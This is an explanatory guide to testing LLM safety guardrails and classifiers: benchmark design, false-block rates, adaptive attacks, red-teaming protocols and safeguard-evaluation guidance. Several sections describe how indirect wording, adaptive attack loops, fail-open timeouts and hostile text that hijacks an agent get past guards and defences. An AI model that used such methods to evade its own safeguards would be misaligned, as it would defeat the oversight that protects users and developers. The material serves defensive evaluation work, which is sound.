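A fixed test set is a collection of exchanges that people have already labeled with the right verdict. The developer runs the guardrail on each one and counts its errors. Because the exchanges stay the same, the developer can compare two guardrails fairly, or check whether a new version is better than the old one. But the test doesn't include attackers who adapt to the guardrail, so a good score shows little about how well it would stop them.

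### A test plan in six parts

Suppose the mail assistant's developer wants to test a classifier for Rule 1, the ban on weapons details. A reasonable plan uses six sets, in this order:

| Test set | Example for Rule 1 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful requests | A plain request for production steps | Miss rate without any disguise |
| 2. Harmless requests that look harmful | A question about a historical nerve gas attack | False block rate near the rule's limit |
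| 3. Ordinary traffic | A random sample of real exchanges | False block rate for most users |
| 4. Several languages | The first three sets, written by local speakers | Both error rates in each language |
| 5. Long conversations | A project that looks dangerous only after many turns | Misses that single messages can't reveal |
| 6. Known attack classes | Requests disguised as role-play or code | Miss rate for each class |

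The order saves work, because a classifier that misses plain requests needs retraining before anyone tests it on disguised ones.

The second and third sets both contain harmless text, but they reveal different faults. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt. On indirect requests that the protected model would have answered, the guard's catch rate rose from 24% to 98%. The retrained guard flagged only 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 16% of the same prompts rewritten in indirect language. A test on ordinary traffic alone would have missed this fault. Adding harmless examples in all three wordings to the training data cut the false alarms on the rewritten prompts to about 1%, while the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

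A developer also needs separate results for each language. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts in English and Chinese. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 69.1 in English and 57.4 in Chinese, while the other 17 scored higher in Chinese. Products that display the model's reasoning also need a test set for that reasoning. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.4 on prompts and 83.6 on final replies, but 75.7 on reasoning.

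### Comparing guards at the same false block rate

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor way to compare guards. On the mail assistant, where users ask for weapons details in one exchange in 10,000, a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

The problem also affects test sets with a much larger share of harmful prompts. In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. It set every filter to its strictest level and tested them with 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. The table shows the results for the input filters, with accuracy calculated from the counts.

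| Filter | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) | 94.7% |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) | 98.5% |
| Platform 3 | 114 (93%) | 131 (13.1%) | 87.5% |
| A program that blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 89.0% |

Platform 3 is less accurate than no filter at all, while Platform 1 scores well on accuracy even though it missed nearly half the jailbreaks. The rates of missed jailbreaks and false blocks are more useful than accuracy. Platform 2 stopped almost as many jailbreaks as Platform 3 with about a twentieth of the false blocks, so it was the better filter. The tests were run before March 10, 2025, and the platforms have probably changed their filters since.

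F1 scores can be misleading too. About 57% of the prompts in Wu and colleagues' test are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score about 73. Llama Guard 4 scored lower, at 66.5 across both languages, but that doesn't mean flagging everything would be better.

Comparing Platform 1 with Platform 2 is harder, because Platform 1 might catch more jailbreaks if it also blocked six harmless prompts. A fair comparison first gives every guard the same false block rate. Karne did this for seven guards:

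1. Run each guard on 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts.
2. Set its threshold so that it flags 100 of them, or 1%.
3. Keep that threshold fixed and count how many harmful requests the guard catches.

The target false-positive rate should depend on the product. At 1%, the mail assistant would produce about 10,000 false flags a day. A target of 0.05% would be more realistic, but then only five of the 10,000 prompts would exceed the threshold, and adding or removing one unusual prompt would move the threshold noticeably. To set it reliably, the developer would need a sample of 100,000 prompts or more.

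AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee good performance at the threshold in use. WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, had an AUC of 0.96 on Karne's indirect requests but caught only 54% of them at the 1% setting. AUC can also stay the same while a fixed threshold starts flagging far more people. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore uses a more direct measure for probes after an update to the main model, the actual false block rate divided by the target rate. A result of 5 means five times as many false blocks as intended.

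Published comparisons often leave each guard at its default setting. *Exstill* (2026) compares guards this way on 72,229 items from 21 public test sets in six languages. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The larger of the paper's own two guards flagged 9.8%, and its English F1 score was 13 to 15 points above Llama Guard 4's. These figures can't show whether Llama Guard 4 is worse at recognising harm or just has a more lenient threshold.

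### Ten guard models on 1,445 prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. Of the prompts, 935 called for a refusal and 510 were harmless. Most came from public collections of jailbreaks and ordinary conversations, but Young wrote 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Each guard judged each prompt once.

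| Guard | Accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 60.7% | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
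| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama Guard 7B (community version) | 38.0% | 4.5% | 99.4% | Not given | Not given |

Qwen3Guard's lead over the other nine guards was statistically significant. The lower ranks are less informative, because the guards had very different false block rates. Young concludes that smaller guards can outperform larger ones, partly because the small Llama Guard 3 was more accurate than the large one. But the small one failed to allow 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the large one. The large one might have done better if both had the same false block rate.

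Some failures came from unreadable verdicts. Granite Guardian 3.2 caught about half of the harmful prompts and explicitly allowed only 12.5%. For most of the rest, the test software couldn't find a verdict in its output. Granite Guardian and Nemotron sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Young warns that a guard could produce harmful content this way. However, users don't normally see a guard's output, so the more likely danger is that the application treats a missing verdict as permission.

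The instructions around the prompt also affected accuracy. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven instruction templates, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. Developers should test a guard with the exact template their product will use.

### Why scores fall on new prompts

All nine guards with separate results were less accurate on the new prompts. A possible reason is contamination, meaning that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A contaminated guard can score well by recognising prompts from its training, which does not help it classify new ones.

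The accuracy figures exaggerate the fall, though, because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones. A lenient guard loses accuracy on the new set even if it recognises harm equally well in both. The published figures make it possible to estimate the results for harmful prompts alone:

| Guard | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
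|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | About 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | About 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | About 22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard really did much worse on the new prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B did about equally badly on the old and new prompts, so its 26-point fall in accuracy came almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts.

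Contamination may not be the main cause even for Qwen3Guard. The new prompts also stated their aims less openly, and Karne's results suggest that this alone could produce a similar drop. When Karne changed only the wording of each request, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a competing guard, flags a possible leak of test data for NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard on Aegis 2.0, a public test set. Nemotron scored slightly above the largest Qwen3Guard there (0.87 against 0.86 on prompts), but well below it on three other sets (0.68 to 0.72 against 0.80 to 0.89). *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that other NVIDIA guards were trained on the Aegis 2.0 collection. Such training could teach a guard the collection's style and labelling habits even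 if no test items were copied.

A developer can reduce contamination by writing some test items after the guard's release and keeping them private. Developers can also contaminate a test themselves if they adjust the threshold or training data after every run, because this gradually fits the guard to the test set. A second set, used only for final decisions, gives a fairer result.

### Weighing security, speed and usefulness together

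A guard that catches many attacks may be too slow or block too many honest users. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose judging jailbreak guardrails on all three qualities:

- Security is the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, and the share that also obtain a harmful answer.
- Efficiency is the extra delay and the extra graphics-processor memory.
- Usefulness is the false block rate on harmless prompts.

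One study tested 13 guardrail set-ups around Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with nine kinds of attack. Each set-up's overall score is the average of five measures, each rescaled so that the best guardrail scored 1 and the worst 0. The table shows a selection.

| Guardrail | Attacks that passed the guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 23.7% | n/a |
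| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 1 |
| WildGuard on replies | 15.8% | 15.8% | 4 |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 70.4% | 22.7% | 7 |
| GuardReasoner on replies | 14.1% | 14.1% | 11 |
| SmoothLLM | 49.0% | 30.3% | 12 |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | 28.0% | 13.5% | 13 |

GuardReasoner, which reasons before each verdict, allowed the fewest successful attacks when it checked prompts, but it came last overall because it was slow and used a lot of memory. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier, came first although it missed most attacks. The combined rank gives memory as much weight as successful attacks, which few developers would choose. If the ranking excluded speed and memory, GuardReasoner would move from eleventh to first when checking replies, and Prompt Guard would fall to seventh. A safer approach is to set limits for delay, cost and false blocks, then choose the most secure guardrail within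 them.

Some of the individual results are more useful than the ranking. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of a set of harmless prompts that looked suspicious when it checked only the prompt, but less than 5% when it also checked the reply. Checking replies took longer. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, made the system less secure. The success rate of one set of multi-turn attacks rose from 22.7% to 89.3%.

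The averages also don't show that nearly all the guardrails did little to stop attacks that developed over several turns and adapted to the model's answers. These attacks succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail. One guardrail reduced the rate to 64%, but with each of the others it stayed at 85% or higher.

### A flagged prompt is not always a prevented harm

Llama Guard stopped about 30% of attacks when it checked prompts, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell by only one percentage point. Most of the attacks it stopped would have failed anyway, because the model would have refused or given a useless answer. In Bengali, 95% of attacks passed Llama Guard, but only 4.4% succeeded, the same share as without it.

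To measure what a guardrail adds, a developer has to run the system with and without it:

> harm prevented = harmful answers without the guardrail − harmful answers with it

The output filters in Unit 42's test blocked at most two of the 123 jailbreaks, partly because the model itself often refused and left nothing to block. The number of blocks therefore can't show whether the filters were poor or just had few harmful responses to block.

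Karne tested this directly with newer models in 2026. He took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. Given eight attempts at each version, Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. The model refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and two automated graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of these.

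The next table shows how many indirect requests each guard caught at a 1% false block rate. Latent Guard, like the probes, reads the main model's activations.

| Guard | Caught, if the model refused | Caught, if the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
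| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every guard did worse on the requests that the model answered than on those it refused. Raising the false block rate to 10% didn't remove the gap. The attention probe caught the most refused requests but less than half as many answered ones as gpt-oss-safeguard, so the choice of measure can change which guard looks best. Karne argues that the model and the guards fail on the same requests because they both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

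Karne argues that a guard adds nothing by catching a request the model would refuse anyway. That seems too strong, because a developer may later switch to a model that answers the request, and flags can help identify a persistent attacker. But a developer choosing between two guards should give most weight to the requests that the current model answers. The study tested mainly one protected model, with single messages in English, so the developer has to repeat the measurement with the product's own model.

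### Errors in labels and graders

Test results depend on the labels being right. If 2% of a test's "harmful" requests are actually harmless, even a perfect guard will appear to miss 2%.

People can reasonably disagree about the hardest cases. In one of Young's new prompts, the user asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. An attacker might ask this, but so might any employee after a training course. The reviewers of the new prompts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that they applied the same standard, but not that another developer's policy would give the same verdicts. The mail assistant's developer should relabel public test items under Rule 1 and separately report items on which the reviewers disagreed.

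Automated labels are cheaper than human ones but can contain the same errors as the guards they are used to test. Wu and colleagues labelled items by a majority vote of three language models and sent an item to people only when no model in the majority correctly quoted supporting text. If all three made the same mistake and quoted real text, no person would review the item. One of the three was a Qwen model, so the labels might favour Qwen3Guard.

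Tests of whole systems also need a grader to decide whether an answer was harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack, so a partly useful answer counted as a failed attack. A grader can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal because it contains refusal wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* tests nine guards for this fault.

If the developer knows how often the grader errs, simple arithmetic can correct the result. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes:

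> true success rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a grader marks 5% of attacks as successful. It catches 90% of the attacks that really succeeded (*s*) and wrongly marks 3% of the failed ones as successes (*f*). The true success rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%, so more than half of the reported successes are grader errors. To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to check a random sample of both the reported successes and the reported failures, because checking only the successes would miss the harmful answers that the grader overlooked.

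### What no misses in 1,000 tests can show

Suppose the classifier for Rule 1 catches all of 1,000 harmful test requests. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *m* for which that chance is 5%:

> (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
>
> *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

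In general, the limit after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*. At a miss rate of 0.3%, the mail assistant would miss about 110 of the roughly 36,500 requests for weapons details it receives in a year. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a miss.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 1,000 requests are 100 requests in ten similar wordings each, a guard that recognises one wording will probably recognise the other nine. The evidence is then closer to that from 100 independent tests, for which the limit is about 3%. If 1,000 tests are divided equally among ten languages, each language has 100 tests, so the limit for each is also about 3%.

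The limit applies only to requests like those sampled for the test. A perfect result on old public jailbreaks would have given no assurance about Young's new prompts, on which Qwen3Guard's catch rate was less than half as high.

The same formula applies to false blocks. A guardrail that flags none of 1,000 ordinary exchanges in a test could still have a false block rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 wrongly flagged exchanges a day on the mail assistant.

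### Testing the whole system

A guard can pass every test by itself and still fail in the product, as Anthropic found when its software kept sending text after a correct flag. Results also depend on where the guard runs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports tests of agents that control a body such as a robot. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks at the perception stage and 18.39% at the planning stage, so developers can't assume that a false alarm rate measured at one stage will hold at another. They should also record how many tasks the complete system finishes and how long it takes.

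Next, the developer can test for routes around the check by choosing a harmless phrase, setting the check to flag it every time, and sending it through every part of the product. For the mail assistant, this includes the chat window, the programming interface, attachments, incoming messages, saved notes, retried requests and any backup model. The phrase should also appear at the end of the longest permitted input, in case the check reads only the beginning. If the phrase isn't flagged, the developer has found a gap that classifier scores would not have revealed.

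The developer also has to decide what happens when the check doesn't finish in time. A system that fails open lets the exchange through, and one that fails closed blocks or holds it. If 0.1% of the mail assistant's checks time out and the system fails open, about 1,000 exchanges a day go unchecked. Random timeouts add little to a miss rate of 5%. But if very long inputs cause timeouts, a user could learn to get past the check every time.

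Failing closed also has a drawback, since an outage of the check stops the whole service. The choice can depend on what is at stake. During an outage, the assistant could keep searching a user's mail but hold every outgoing message and refuse biology and chemistry questions until the check is working again.

Developers can test these decisions on a copy of the system. They switch the check off, slow it past its time limit, and make it return an unreadable verdict, as Granite Guardian 3.2 did in Young's study. In each case they record whether the exchange passes, waits or stops. After restoring the check, they also need to confirm that it examines the held messages before the software sends them.

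## Testing a guardrail against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence works and changes method accordingly, for example by rewording a refused request and trying again. A fixed test set doesn't measure how well a guardrail resists such attackers, because all its prompts are written before the test begins. To measure this, the developer has to let people or programs attack the guardrail and adjust their attacks based on how it responds.

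### Why fixed tests overstate security

Suppose the mail assistant's injection detector catches all 500 planted messages in a public collection. Researchers probably chose messages that had worked on earlier models, and some may have been in the detector's training data. An attacker can try new wordings on a private account until one works. The perfect score doesn't show how many attempts that would take.

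In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li compared one attempt with many on the same 21 scenarios. The attacker, a language model, saw each response from the agent under attack and could change its approach for up to 15 rounds. The agent treated every round as a new conversation. The attack success rate was at most 1% in the first round and between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds.

Some of that rise could come from persistence alone. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed about 14% of the time in 15 independent attempts, even if it learned nothing from its failures. To separate persistence from adaptation, testers would need a comparison group of attackers who made 15 attempts without seeing the responses. Either way, a test that allows one attempt per scenario greatly understates what a patient attacker can do.

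Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a developer who tests with only one probably misses many weaknesses. The models under attack also had different weaknesses. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The samples were small, with 95% intervals of 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4.

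### Twelve published defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the attackers adapted to each defence, most rates rose above 90%.

The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, it chose the type of attack program it expected to work best. Each program proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next attempt. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

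| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
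| | MELON | 95% |

The clearest evidence comes from defences tested against both fixed and adapted attacks on one benchmark, AgentDojo. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%. Adapted attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against all three defences, so the low rates were mostly due to weak attacks.

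Keeping MELON's design secret gave little protection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the instruction for them probably came from the outside text. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time when the attack program knew the design, and 76% when it had no information about MELON.

These percentages don't predict how often a stranger's email would fool the mail assistant. The team gave its attackers large computing budgets and let those attacking detectors see the confidence score after each attempt. It wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and didn't measure how much effort a real attacker would need. The tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best of the twelve. For StruQ, for example, an attack counted as successful if it made the model print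 a chosen phrase, which is easier than making an agent send a file.

Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but their results rule out relying on one to stop a skilled attacker with time to practise.

### Lessons for test design

A fixed test is still an easy way to reject a bad guardrail, because a guardrail that misses old attacks is unlikely to stop new ones. A low attack success rate on such a test is much weaker evidence that a guardrail is good. According to Nasr and colleagues, defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

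A successful automated attack proves that the guardrail has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the attack program was too weak. The developer shouldn't train the guardrail against the same program that will later test it, because the guardrail could learn to resist only that program's attacks.

People find weaknesses that programs miss. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a large group of human participants, counted together, succeeded every time. The group's combined result matters because a guardrail has failed if anyone can break it, but it doesn't show that the average person is a better attacker than the program. The paper recommends telling human testers how the defence works.

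The developer also has to check the grader. Most automated graders are language models, and an attack program that gets its score from a grader may end up fooling the grader instead of the guardrail. Nasr and colleagues inspected the successful attacks by hand for this reason.

Finally, the developer has to decide what attackers in the test can see. The paper distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, those who see its numerical scores, and those who see only its answers. The mail assistant's users see only answers. It makes sense to let testers see the scores first, because they then learn more from each attempt and find weaknesses faster. If they break the guardrail, a second test without the scores can show how much harder the attack is for an ordinary user.

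### A red-teaming protocol

Anthropic compared the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by paying people to attack them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a protocol that other developers could adapt:

1. Choose eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the system should refuse to answer.
2. Put the questions to a model without safeguards. From its answers, a language model writes a rubric for each question, which is a list of the important information a full answer contains.
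3. Give testers access to the protected model and ask for one method that works on all eight questions. Testers also report how long they took to develop it.
4. Have language models count how many rubric items each answer meets. An answer passes if it meets at least half as many as the unprotected model's answer.
5. Record a high-risk vulnerability if one attack passes on more than five of the eight questions.
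6. Pay testers according to how many questions their attack answers, up to a maximum of between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.
7. Divide the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries.

The comparison with an unprotected model matters because some ways of disguising a request make the model's answers much worse. If the unprotected model's answer meets 16 rubric items, a jailbroken answer must meet at least eight to pass. An evasive or confused answer fails even if no classifier blocked it.

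The half-way mark is a convention, though. Each rubric item counts equally, so an answer could pass without the step that makes a weapon work, or fail despite containing it. A developer could ask subject experts to mark the essential items, then report results on those items separately.

When counting queries, Anthropic included only those from testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to leave out people using the free access for other purposes. This is sensible, but the filter depends on the classifier under test. If the classifier refuses fewer requests, Anthropic could end up leaving out more genuine testers.

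Testers could use most of this protocol to test the mail assistant's Rule 2, on sending mailbox content. They would plant messages in eight mailboxes, then check the software's records to see whether a private file went to an address the user never chose, so they wouldn't need a rubric.

### What 13 findings against one can show

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's oldest system and one in its newest. But they sent the oldest system far more queries, so its rate of vulnerabilities per query was only 3.7 times as high. The 95% intervals in the table were calculated from the published counts.

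| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals treat vulnerabilities as rare events that occur independently. If testers would find λ of them on average in a campaign of a given size, the chance that they find one or none is:

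> e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

The probability of testers making one or fewer discoveries falls to 2.5% when the expected number, λ, is about 5.57. Dividing that by 198,000 queries gives an upper limit for the newest system of about 0.028 discoveries per thousand queries. The lower limit, about 0.0001 per thousand, is the rate at which testers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding anything.

The intervals for the oldest and newest systems mostly overlap. Intervals can overlap even when two systems differ, but a direct comparison also fails to show a clear difference. The newest system received about 22% of the two campaigns' combined queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, it would account for about three of the 14 findings on average, and for one or none about 15% of the time. The counts are compatible with the newest system being anywhere from more than 100 times less vulnerable per query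 than the oldest to nearly twice as vulnerable.

A longer campaign could have settled the question. At the same rate of discovery, 695,000 queries to the newest system would have produced three or four findings. If the newest system had three findings and the older system had 13 in the same number of queries, the difference would be unlikely to be chance. Two equally vulnerable systems would produce a gap at least that large in the newest system's favour only about 1% of the time.

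These calculations understate the uncertainty because queries aren't independent. One tester may send thousands of small variations on a single idea. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and sent about 114 queries an hour, so many of them probably used scripts. A campaign with more scripted queries can have a lower rate per query even if the system is no safer.

Changes to the questions and rewards before the last two campaigns could also have affected the counts, as could changes in who did the testing. Anthropic gave testers sample questions with their rubrics, which should have helped them and made the newer systems look worse than they are. It also raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question and reduced them for attacks that worked on fewer. The lower rewards may have hidden some vulnerabilities, because an attack that gets answers to six questions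 counts as high-risk but became less profitable to report.

Discovery times have a similar problem. The newest system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that every other system's quickest discovery took less time. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The times are also the testers' own estimates.

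The best sign of progress may be how much the attacks achieved. Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the unprotected model's detail. The single attack on the newest system didn't, so it must have got answers to six or seven. But a reward programme can miss what specialists find. The cascade's programme missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts developed. A fairer comparison of two systems would assign the same testers to them at random, with the same questions, rewards and time, without telling them which system was which.

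### Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient

A vulnerability rate doesn't tell a developer whether to release a product. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published guidance on this decision in February 2025. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. A usage policy might forbid users to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The matching requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so.
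2. List the safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the system, some control who has access, and others keep the first two effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming results, fixed tests and automated attacks. Outside organisations should either collect some of this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim in step 1, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

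The first step, which is easy to skip and changes the result most, is to state a claim specific enough for red-teamers to try to disprove. An example is "A person without specialist training can't get weapons details from the mail assistant within 50 hours." No test could establish the broader claim that no user can get them. The narrower claim also makes clear the developer's assumption about who will attack.

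In May 2025 UK AISI and several partners published an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer first estimates how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. If it isn't practical to test all the safeguards together, the developer can test them separately and combine the results. The developer then uses a model to estimate how far that effort would reduce real misuse, and compares the remaining risk with a limit set in advance.

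To use invented figures, suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to get weapons details from the mail assistant, and red-teaming suggests that a working jailbreak takes 30 hours to develop. If only 5% of those people would persist that long, ten get through. The 30 hours comes from a test, but the 5% is largely a guess about human behaviour. The estimate also depends on nobody sharing a method, because if one of the ten publishes a universal jailbreak, the other 190 can copy it in minutes.

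### What outside testers need

Developers know their own systems best, but they may overlook the same weaknesses when testing that they overlooked when building. They also have a commercial interest in good results. Anthropic and OpenAI both let UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their safeguards before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe the access that proved useful:

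- Versions of the model with some or all safeguards removed. Testers can develop an attack against weak protection first, then adapt it to stronger protection. They can also compare a jailbroken answer with an unrestricted one.
- Early versions of the safeguards, so that the developer can repair a fault before release.
- Documents on how the safeguards work, which weaknesses the developer already knows about, and exactly which requests the policy prohibits.
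- Classifier scores, or the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, which show testers how close an attempt came to success.
- Controls for switching off individual safeguards and account bans. Testers can then find a weakness in one layer that another layer would normally hide, and they don't lose their accounts partway through.

Both companies also recommend repeated rounds of testing rather than a single test before launch. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the system after each round, and the testing began again. Some of the faults were outside the classifiers, in product settings that let harmful content in or out unchecked.

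CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, shows why testers need several kinds of expertise. CAISI found two ordinary software flaws that seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent through hostile text. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Tests of the software or the model alone could easily have missed this attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

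Results obtained with so much access overstate what an ordinary attacker could do. OpenAI reports that by the end of the rapid testing period, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and triggered many moderation flags in the process. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that defeated leading deployed classifiers but also generated many flags. Whether such an attack succeeds in practice therefore depends partly on how well the developer detects suspicious patterns across many queries.

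Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers relied on non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The arrangement is voluntary, so a developer that expects bad results can decline to take part. Public reward programmes are open to more people but give them less information. Anthropic uses both public programmes and expert teams, because the programmes attract many varied reports while the teams are better at finding complex weaknesses.

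### What an impossibility proof rules out

Even the best red-teaming can only fail to find a weakness, so researchers have also asked what mathematics can establish about guardrails. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, set out the argument in a preprint, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* later published his proof, according to NIST. In outline, it has four premises:

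1. The guardrails around an AI system amount to a finite set of rules for checking whether its behaviour is acceptable.
2. People can express a harmful request in unlimited ways, because ordinary language is so flexible.
3. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. In a later version by Gregory Chaitin, any program that checks proofs leaves some truth that it can't establish.
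4. The same limit applies to guardrails, which are also checkers with finite rules.

Vassilev concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that gets the system to disregard them.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise. When a checker can't settle a case, that is a security weakness only if the system goes ahead anyway. No prompt can get past a program whose single rule is to refuse every request, but nobody would want to use that program. The conclusion therefore has to be about guardrails that also let useful requests through.

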